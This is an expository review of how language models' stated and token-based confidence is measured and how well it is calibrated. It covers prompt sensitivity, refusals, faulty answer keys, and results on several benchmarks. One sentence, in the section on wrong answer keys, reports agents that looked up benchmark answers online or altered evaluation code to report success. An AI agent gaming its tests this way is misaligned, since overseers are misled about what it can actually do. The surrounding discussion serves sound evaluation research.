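Even for a single model with fixed answers, the confidence figure depends on how testers obtain it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang gave five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four sets of questions and asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. To isolate the effect of the method, they kept each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked correct fixed, then calculated the answer's token confidence several times with different text in front of it. Token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so the same answer can be likely after one prompt and unlikely after another.

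| Confidence figure for the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

With the bare question, token confidence averaged 0.15 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, it averaged 0.73 and was above accuracy in all 20. The average ECE hardly changed, because ECE ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. AUROC rose sharply, so the prompt also changed how token confidence ranked the answers. A researcher would conclude that stated confidence is better than token confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones if they used the bare question, but worse if they used the original prompt. The measure with the lower ECE also changed with the prompt in 8 of the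 20 combinations, and in those 8 the 95% intervals excluded a tie under both prompts.

Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking for only a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence. Kim and Kang also found the shift in larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

The rule for marking answers also mattered. The study's usual rule accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by about 11 points on the three question sets where the study compared the two rules. When the prompt was the bare question, token confidence was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence above it, so the stricter rule brought accuracy closer to token confidence and further from stated confidence. This changed the ECE gap between them by 0.181.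 With the original prompt, both kinds of confidence were already above accuracy, and the gap changed by only 0.005. Using a different ECE estimator, such as a smoothed version, mattered far less than changing the prompt and never moved the average gap by more than 0.027.

For multiple-choice questions, testers also have to decide how to calculate confidence from token probabilities. A model can assign some probability to tokens that are not answer letters, such as the first word of an explanation. Testers can use the raw probability of the chosen letter or rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. Papers call the result ECE in both cases. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two methods across five small open models, five benchmarks and five prompts. The choice of method changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, ECE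 was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after rescaling. Part of the average change came from a mismatch in their software, which used one rule to identify the chosen letter and another to grade it. With a single rule, the average change was 0.114.

A model's stated confidence varies with the wording of the request. For *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues asked nine models to state their confidence, wording the request in seven ways. Some requests changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, or 0 to 10), others replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and others offered a list of phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". For one answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

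That was an extreme case. Across all questions, the standard deviation of a model's confidence in one answer averaged 0.10. It was about 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for the smallest model, OLMo-7B, close to the 0.27 that random numbers would give. Changing the instruction for answering the question, but not the confidence request, produced a standard deviation of only 0.03.

A method could score well on the usual measures without being stable. P(True), in which a model judges its own answer, had the highest average AUROC of the five methods tested, but it varied more with the prompt than Platt-scaled token confidence. Stability alone is not enough, since an estimator that always reports 0.5 would be perfectly stable. Platt-scaled token confidence was stable partly because it assigned similar values to almost every answer, including answers with different meanings.

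The wording of an answer can also affect the confidence a model reports when testers ask for it in a separate step. Kim and Kang supplied answers to the models and asked only for a probability. When several spellings of a trivia answer were accepted as correct, the models gave the standard one 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. They gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one.

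Some findings hold when the question is reworded. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that all five main models stated confidence far above their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. Every model was overconfident both when first asked for a decimal and when later asked, in different words, for a percentage, but the size of the gap changed. A large gap in one direction is therefore easier to trust than its exact size or a ranking of models that differ by a few points.

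### Replies that drop out of the count

A test can score stated confidence only if its software finds a number in the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee recorded how often it did, using 500 questions for each combination of model, benchmark and prompt. With one prompt wording, the software found a number in Mistral-7B's replies to 1 of 500 questions on one benchmark, 3 on another and 23 on a third. With other wordings, it often found one in more than 80% of replies. They limited the confidence reply to eight tokens, so a model that began with a sentence could reach the limit before giving the number.

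The study left unreadable replies out of expected calibration error (ECE), as is common, but excluded any combination in which fewer than 80% of replies were readable. Without such a rule, a calibration score could be based on a single readable reply. Averaging the readable share over all prompts would hide combinations with few readable replies, because Mistral-7B's average would be a moderate 60% to 70%.

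Replies that software cannot read are left out of the result, and they may differ from those that remain. In Kim and Kang's study, the software could read at least 90% of replies in nearly every combination. The lowest share, 89.8%, came from a question set with long answers, where the model often reached its length limit before giving a probability. If answer length is linked to accuracy, leaving out these replies would bias the result.

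The earlier example of 100 answers shows how large this bias can be. Ten of the 40 answers at 0.9 confidence were wrong. If the software failed to read the confidence figure in six of those ten, or 6% of all replies, the remaining 94 answers would have an ECE of 0.03 instead of 0.08. Accuracy would rise from 70% to 74%, and the overall overconfidence of 0.04 would become slight underconfidence.

Refusals raise the same problem, except that the model's own behaviour determines which cases are missing. Suppose the model that always reports a confidence of 0.95 takes a test of 100 four-option questions. Its accuracy is 95% on the 50 easy questions and 40% on the 50 hard ones. A second version of the model refuses all the hard questions. The table gives the expected scores.

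| Behaviour and scoring | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.275 | 0.295 |
| Refuses hard questions; refusals left out | 0 | 0.048 |
| Refuses hard questions; refusals scored as guesses at 25% | 0 | 0.118 |
| Refuses hard questions; refusals scored as wrong at 0% | 0 | 0.024 |

Refusing is a real improvement here, because the model no longer claims 95% confidence on questions it usually gets wrong. But the size of the improvement depends on how refusals are scored. Leaving them out scores the model as if the test contained only easy questions. Counting a refusal as a wrong answer with 0% confidence is even more generous, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect Brier score. Counting refusals as random guesses, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues do, at least penalizes the model for the questions it did not answer. ECE is zero under all three methods,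 so it can't distinguish them, and readers also need to know what share of questions the model attempted.

Small details of the procedure can also change the calibration a test reports. Yang, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the first as the model's confidence. They skipped the question if the first reply didn't attempt an answer, but counted any later reply without an answer as a mismatch, which lowered the confidence.

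Refusals usually lower the score in tests of accuracy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe tests that counted it as a failure when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks through a series of actions) declined a task or stopped without explanation. If a study scored accuracy this way but left refusals out of its calibration score, the two scores would cover different sets of cases.

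### Wrong answer keys

Even when a test scores every reply, an error in the answer key can make a confident correct answer look like overconfidence, as in the earlier trivia test. If the key rejects correct answers on a share e of the questions, a model with true accuracy a appears to have accuracy a(1 − e), and its measured overconfidence rises by a × e. A perfectly calibrated model whose stated confidence is always 0.95 would seem overconfident by nearly 0.05 on a test where the key rejected correct answers to 5% of the questions.

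Error rates of this size are common in older benchmarks. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. One question began "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and asked how many bags of cookies there were, but the answer key listed 2. The researchers removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, because they were badly written, and corrected the key for one more. They also removed 86 of 250 questions from HotpotQA, a reading test, mostly because they were too open-ended for a complete list of acceptable answers.

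On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The count of faulty questions is a minimum, because the method misses any question on which all the models agreed with a bad key. But on most of the benchmarks, no model tested in early 2025 answered every question correctly even after the faulty ones were removed, so not all the confident errors on an old benchmark are noise.

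Tests of agents can contain such errors in more places, because the task, the simulated user and the expected result all have to be right. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated customer and looks up or changes bookings. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier review, by Cuadron and colleagues, found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. In the worst case, where all 24 tasks reject correct work, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence would appear to succeed 47% of the time. Its measured overconfidence would be 0.43, entirely because of errors in the test.

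The actual effect was smaller but clear. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks. On the sound tasks, accuracy rose for all agents, and calibration improved more noticeably than any other aspect of reliability they measured. Consistency from run to run and robustness to changed conditions did not reliably improve. This pattern would be expected if confident, correct work had been marked wrong because of bad answer keys. But ambiguous tasks may also be harder, and removing hard tasks lowers the ECE of any overconfident agent, which could explain some of the improvement. The sound subset is also small, so its scores vary more by chance.

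*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that a standard agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on 39.6% of attempts across all the same airline tasks. The rate rose to 49.4% when tasks with wrong answer keys were removed, and to 52.3% when tasks with faulty user instructions were removed as well. If the agent had always stated 60% confidence, removing both groups would have reduced its overconfidence from 0.20 to 0.08. The last success rate corresponds to 31 remaining tasks, whereas Rabanser and colleagues kept 26, so two studies that use a cleaned τ-bench may not be using the same test.

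The errors matter even more for measures of repeated success, because one wrong mark spoils a run of successes. Kirgis and colleagues studied records of agents' actions on the airline tasks and found that task errors and ambiguities lowered the measured rate of success on all five attempts by nearly 50%.

Even with a correct answer key, a test reports the wrong accuracy if its software misreads the answers. When Karmakar and Chatterjee told models to reason step by step on a science test, average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Their software looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line, but the models had put it inside a sentence. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised measured accuracy to 76%.

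Scoring errors can also make an overconfident system look calibrated. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found benchmark answers online or altered the evaluation code to report success. An agent that was highly confident in such a run would get credit for both accuracy and calibration, although it had not shown it could do the task.

### What a calibration report should state

Kim and Kang and Karmakar and Chatterjee both end with reporting checklists. Together with the problems of refusals and faulty keys, they suggest that someone repeating a calibration test would need the following:

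- the version of the question set, with a list of any questions the testers removed or marked differently
- the exact model, its sampling settings and its limits on reply length
- the full prompts for the answer and for the confidence figure, including any text that the chat software adds
- the source of the confidence figure and, for token confidence, the text in front of the answer, the formula for combining tokens and any rescaling over the options
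- the rules for extracting and marking answers
- the number of refusals and unreadable replies for each model, question set and prompt, and how the testers scored them
- accuracy, signed overconfidence and a ranking score such as AUROC alongside ECE, with the method of estimating ECE and its bins
- intervals for the differences between models or methods, calculated on the same questions

Testers should also keep the complete replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee could find and fix their marking error only because they still had the original text, and other researchers can use such records to apply a different marking rule without running the models again. For stated confidence, Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend repeating the test with at least one other wording that changes the scale and the form of the request. For anyone using the figures to decide which answers to accept, the most relevant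 wording is the one the working system will use. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token confidence under one prompt did not carry over to another, even when the answers were the same.

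## How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy on questions

On average, language models overstate how often they are right. The size of the error depends heavily on how hard the questions are, and many models understate their accuracy on easy ones. The main evidence comes from three tests that asked commercial models to give a numerical confidence with each answer, so it covers stated confidence but not confidence measured from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated samples.

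### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing in advance to the analyses they would run and report. They tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. The overall result, 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, combines six very different sets of questions, and the researchers don't explain how they weighted the sets. Weighting their detailed results by the number of questions lowers these figures to 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

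The table averages the eleven models' results on five of the sets.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles from the law-school test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

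In the last row, unlike the others, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, told the model it had written them, and asked how likely each was to be right. The 52% is just the share of supplied answers that were true. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, while o3 gave them 54%.

The models also differed widely on the same set of questions. On the logic puzzles, four models got 95% to 97% right, and none was overconfident by more than five percentage points. The other seven got 29% to 45% right, though their stated confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. These figures cover 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those for which every model gave a readable reply.

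OpenAI's o3 was the clearest exception to the general overconfidence. Its average confidence was below its accuracy on the first four sets in the table, by 15 points on the logic puzzles and 22 on the reading questions.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People are most overconfident on hard questions, less so on easier ones, and underconfident on the easiest. Much of the effect can arise without any bias in people or models, such as an unwillingness to admit that a question is beyond them.

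One reason is that confidence can't go above 100%. The models answered 96% of the science questions correctly, so their average confidence could exceed their accuracy by at most four points but could fall below it by much more.

A second reason is that confidence is a noisy signal, because a system can't tell exactly how hard each question is. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The system tries to judge which kind it has been given but is mistaken a quarter of the time. Three quarters of the questions that look easy to it really are easy, so its accuracy on them is

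0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80.

By the same calculation, its accuracy on questions that look hard is 60%. If the system reports 80% confidence for the first group and 60% for the second, it is perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose a tester sorts the same answers by true difficulty. On the hard questions, the system reports 60% confidence three times out of four and 80% the rest of the time, for an average of 65%, but it is right 50% of the time. On the easy questions, it reports 75% on average and is right 90% of the time. It looks overconfident by 15 points on hard questions and underconfident by 15 points on easy ones, even though its stated confidence exactly matches its accuracy over the whole test.

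The hard-easy effect alone is therefore weak evidence that a model judges its answers badly. The errors in this example cancel out over the whole test, whereas those in the study left a nine-point gap. But the size of the overall gap depends on how many hard questions the researchers included, as they acknowledge. A test gives better evidence when the difficulty of each question is apparent to the model, because hidden difficulty then can't explain a failure to adjust its confidence.

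### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty of a single task, guessing a person's age at death. The questions differ in the person's sex and current age, and in the margin allowed for the guess (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

The researchers calculate the true probability from US life tables, which list the chance q_i that someone who reaches age i will die at that age. The chance that a person now aged a will live to age i is

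S_i = (1 − q_a)(1 − q_{a+1}) … (1 − q_{i−1}).

If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, the probability that the guess is right is the sum of the chances of dying at each age in the range:

p = Σ S_i q_i, for i from k − r to k + r.

In a made-up example, a man has reached 90, and his chances of dying are 15% at age 90, 17% at 91 if he lives that long, and 19% at 92 if he lives that long. The model guesses that he will die at 91, give or take one year. The probability that it is right is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.17 + 0.85 × 0.83 × 0.19, or about 0.43. If the model states 60%, it is overconfident by 17 points on this one question. Researchers can calculate this without knowing when any actual man died.

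This probability replaces the usual right-or-wrong mark. The researchers also find the highest probability any guess could have reached on each question, and define difficulty as 1 minus that figure. The best possible guesses would average 56.8%. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 48%. Differences in accuracy make calibration scores hard to compare on most tests, but here they are small enough to matter little.

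With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models' confidence rose with the wider margin, but not nearly enough. Uncertainty about difficulty hardly justifies this. A model may not know the life tables exactly, but the question states the margin, and it takes little knowledge to see that guessing within one year is far harder than guessing within 20.

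### Reasoning models and chat models

The study compares five reasoning models, which companies market as working through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. The two groups' results differ clearly on LifeEval.

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Score (true probability) | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
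| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Confidence figures that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The fifth row is the slope of a line fitted to overconfidence against difficulty. A model that made the best possible guesses would have a slope of 1 if it always stated the same confidence, and 0 if its confidence always matched the true probability. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a slope of 0.053.

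Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they remembered the public life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test, look for signs of this in the explanations given with the answers. It found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in fewer than 1% from the two Claude reasoning models. On answers with no such evidence, ECE was 0.037 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.071 for Claude Sonnet 4, while the chat models ranged from 0.084 to 0.270. Memory of the tables therefore doesn't explain the reasoning models' whole advantage, though Claude Sonnet 4 was only slightly ahead of the best chat model, GPT-4o.

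Whether the advantage extends to ordinary questions is less clear. LifeEval's questions concern an event that nobody can predict exactly, so a model can do well if its confidence reflects how widely ages at death vary. On a trivia question, its confidence has to reflect how reliable its own knowledge is. Average ECE on ordinary questions was similar for the two groups, at 0.10 for reasoning models and 0.12 for chat models on true-or-false trivia, 0.06 and 0.07 on science, and 0.14 and 0.16 on reading. On the supplied answers, Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, had the worst ECE of all eleven models, at 0.45. The chat group also includes older and smaller models, so even the LifeEval result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

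### Two hundred private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested a newer set of models on ConfidenceBench, a test of 200 four-option questions. One of the researchers wrote the questions without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
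- calculations in which a small slip leads to one of the wrong options
- exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel
- facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered all the questions three times. The main measure was the Brier score. A system that guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would be right a quarter of the time, so its expected score would be 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the models scored worse than that, even though all five were right more than half the time.

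The last column of the table gives the score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
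| GPT-5 Nano | 71% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. They are probably right, mainly because of the calibration errors, especially the smoothed version, which was about twice as large for Gemini as for Claude. The Brier scores are weaker evidence. Claude's lead disappears when they are rounded to three decimals, and both models' scores varied from run to run by much more than that lead.

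Their finding that larger models are better calibrated should also be read with caution, because larger models answer more questions correctly, and that alone lowers the Brier score. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, improved on its constant forecast by 0.075, compared with 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.062 for standard GPT-5, so its confidence figures were about as informative as those of much stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better by stating 55% every time. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and its answers were often wrong when the figure was high.

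Reasoning effort had a smaller effect than model choice on Brier scores, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. The difference between standard and high is well within run-to-run variation. Progress between versions was clearer at Anthropic, where the Opus models' score fell from 0.191 for version 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6.

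The unknowable questions are an exception to the hard-easy effect. They were the hardest kind for the human volunteer, who got 28% right, yet the better models were underconfident on them. These models mostly reported 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. The 25% may partly reflect the prompt, which said that 25 means "guessing randomly among the 4 options". Still, the models correctly labelled their answers as guesses. Overconfidence on hard questions seems to be worst when the questions look answerable.

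The human result comes from only one volunteer, so it can't support a comparison between people and AI. The volunteer answered all 200 questions in a single session, with internet access and one minute per question. Their Brier score was close to the best models' scores, but another person might have done much better or worse.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest reported calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on these questions. Accuracy ranged from 2.7% to 13.4%, and calibration error ranged from 73 to 89 percentage points.

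The error here is a root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE:

RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b/n)(accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so for the same bins the result is never smaller than ECE.

The way the organisers chose the questions makes these early results hard to interpret. They sent a question to expert reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, if the models had done worse than chance on average. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter. Such a filter can make a perfectly calibrated model look very overconfident. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 submitted questions and gets 800 right. The filter removes those 800. On the remaining 200, the model's accuracy is zero but its confidence is still 80%, so it appears overconfident by 80 points. Dawid's theorem does not cover this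 case, where answers are sorted by outcome.

In reality, several models had to fail each question for it to be included, and a model that failed once could succeed on a second try, so accuracy stayed a little above zero. But for the models used as filters, a calibration error of 80 points or more is poor evidence of how they would do on other hard questions. Results for later models are better evidence because those models were not used to choose the questions, although they may make some of the same mistakes as the earlier ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the study that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors published in *Nature*, lists these later models separately and notes that their developers had access to the questions.

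The table combines results from that article with newer ones from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The last column is 100 minus accuracy, which is roughly the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 78 |
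| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |

Calibration error has fallen a long way since GPT-4o, but much of the drop comes from more accurate answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has an error of 51, 38 points lower than GPT-4o's. Its error would have been about 54 if it had claimed certainty on every question, so its stated confidence was barely better than that. GPT-5 and the later OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table did better, with errors 17 to 25 points lower than if they had always claimed certainty.

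Comparing models with similar accuracy shows that large improvements in calibration are possible. The second entry on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but a calibration error of 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an error of 72, while the next entry, with an accuracy of 20.3%, has an error of 34. The most accurate entry, at 54.8%, has an error of 39.

Wrong answer keys account for only a small part of these errors. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Those two subjects make up 18% of the exam, so this would affect at most about 5% of all questions. If correct answers were marked wrong on 5% of questions, a model with 50% accuracy would appear about 2.5 points more overconfident, whereas these errors are 40 or 50 points.

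### The same models on different tests

Models that appear in more than one test can get very different results. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy was 34% and its calibration error was 46 points, which almost certainly means large overconfidence, since a model that is right a third of the time has little room to be underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, but on Humanity's Last Exam it did hardly better than a model that always claims certainty. In the study by Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.06 on LifeEval and 0.45 on the supplied answers.

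A statement such as "this model is overconfident by nine points" or a ranking of models from a single test is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which questions were asked. Across tests, though, confidence changes less than accuracy does. In LifeEval, it was too high for narrow margins and too low for wide ones, and it stayed high on expert questions that models mostly got wrong in other tests. A user should discount a high confidence figure more when the question is difficult, even if the same model's high figures have proved accurate on everyday questions.

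Models also tend to be right more often when they state higher confidence. Michael and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with confidence across their question sets. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often at each higher level of confidence, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy had almost no relationship to its confidence. For most of these models, stated confidence is therefore more reliable for deciding which answers to check first than as a literal probability.

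A model can also signal confidence by answering a question instead of declining. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, according to the news site The Decoder. But on the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 86% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This rate measures how readily a model guesses, not how accurate its stated probabilities are, so a model could do badly here and still assign suitably low probabilities to its guesses.

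Most of this evidence concerns the generation of models before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which are far more accurate. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that its organisers launched in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80% right, GPT-6.2 Astra 72% and Gemini 4 Neon 71%. A model that was right 80% of the time and always claimed certainty would have a calibration error of only about 20 points, so a lower calibration error than earlier models had would not by itself mean that the newer models were better at recognising their mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that leading models also still occasionally fail at tasks that people find easy.

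## Confidence in words, internal signals and what readers understand

The tests so far asked models to state their confidence as a number, but chatbot users rarely see one. They see "probably", "I think" or an unqualified statement, and have to judge from the wording how much to trust the answer.

The words a model uses to express confidence are calibrated if they match its accuracy. Researchers call them faithful if they match the model's internal estimate, meaning whatever its own computations indicate about the chance that the answer is right. Readers may still take the words to mean something different from what the model's usage implies. A model that says "certainly" whenever its internal estimate is 95%, but is right only 60% of the time, is faithful but badly calibrated. A model that says "probably" before every answer and is right 70% of the time is reasonably well calibrated, but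 it is unfaithful if its internal estimates range from 40% to 99%. A reader who takes this model's "probably" to mean 90% will be misled.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case of the first kind. The researchers studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used a second language model to score how assertive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared these scores with several estimates of internal confidence. The table shows averages for a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

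| Question set | Accuracy | Assertiveness of wording | Internal confidence (token probabilities) | Internal confidence (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 76% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The model's wording was equally confident on both sets and, on average, close to its internal confidence, but the model got nearly all the exam questions wrong. The scores apply to steps of reasoning, so they are not probabilities that the final answer is right. Still, a reader could not have told from the overall tone that the model was doing far worse on the exam.

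### Giving a phrase a number

Researchers can't compare a phrase with accuracy or internal confidence until they give it a number. Lin and colleagues simply assigned values to five words. Another approach is to use the number people would infer. Gani and colleagues gave a judge model example sentences with scores based on research into how people understand hedging phrases. The model's scores for short texts correlated with human ratings at 0.88.

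A third approach looks at how the model itself uses the phrase. A model might say "perhaps" when it is nearly certain. New readers would misunderstand, but if the model always did this, they could learn to translate. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are consistent in this weaker sense. They define the "marker internal confidence" of a phrase E as the model's average confidence in the S sentences that contain it:

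MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s), over all sentences s that contain E.

To measure confidence in a sentence, the researchers sample more answers to the same question, and a judge model checks which of them contradict the sentence. If two of ten do, the confidence is 0.8. If "I think" appears in four sentences with confidences of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the phrase's value is 0.75.

Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models on 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one phrase per sentence, and counted the absence of a hedge as a marker too. Within a dataset, a model's confidence in a sentence typically differed from the marker's average by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied the averages from one dataset to another, this difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who had learned what its phrases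 meant on one task would misjudge its internal confidence on another by about 26 points.

The phrases' values were also close together. Liu and Cohan measured the spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and it averaged between 0.08 and 0.29. The spread was about 0.57 for the five evenly spaced words that Lin and colleagues used.

The order of the phrases seemed more stable, with a correlation of at least 0.68 between rankings on different datasets for most models, but much of this came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it didn't fall for one small Qwen model. For most of the models in this comparison, the presence of a hedge is therefore a better guide than its wording.

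Liu and Cohan conclude that models fail to apply their own system of phrases consistently. But some of the drift could occur even under a consistent rule. Suppose a model says "probably" whenever its confidence is between 0.5 and 0.9. Most of these cases will be near 0.9 on an easy dataset and near 0.5 on a hard one, so the average will differ under the same rule. The results partly fit this explanation, because the values of the phrases correlated with accuracy on the dataset at above 0.6 for seven of the 13 models. Even so, a reader who learned the meaning of "probably" on easy questions would trust it too much on hard ones.

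Stability can also be a bad sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error, 0.12, when the averages moved between datasets, but its phrases had a spread of only 0.08. If every phrase stands for nearly the same confidence, the values will carry over easily, but the reader will learn very little from them, as with the forecaster that always says 0.70.

Liu and Cohan told four models in a prompt that they had good insight into their own uncertainty. Earlier research had found that this brought models' wording closer to human usage, but it did not solve this problem. The spread between phrases shrank in all four models, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B.

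### Hesitation in long reasoning

Longer reasoning gives a model more room to express doubt, and readers may take the hesitation as a sign of how sure it is. To test this, Gani and colleagues scored each step s by comparing D, the assertiveness of its wording, with C, the model's internal confidence:

F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|

A step that sounds 0.9 sure when internal confidence is 0.6 scores 0.7. The researchers estimated C in three ways:

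- DeepConf measures how strongly the model's token probabilities favour a few candidates at each point.
- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) weights token probabilities using the model's internal states and blends in the confidence of earlier steps, so that early doubt carries forward.
- Resampling restarts the model just before the step, generates ten continuations and counts how many are consistent with what it originally wrote.

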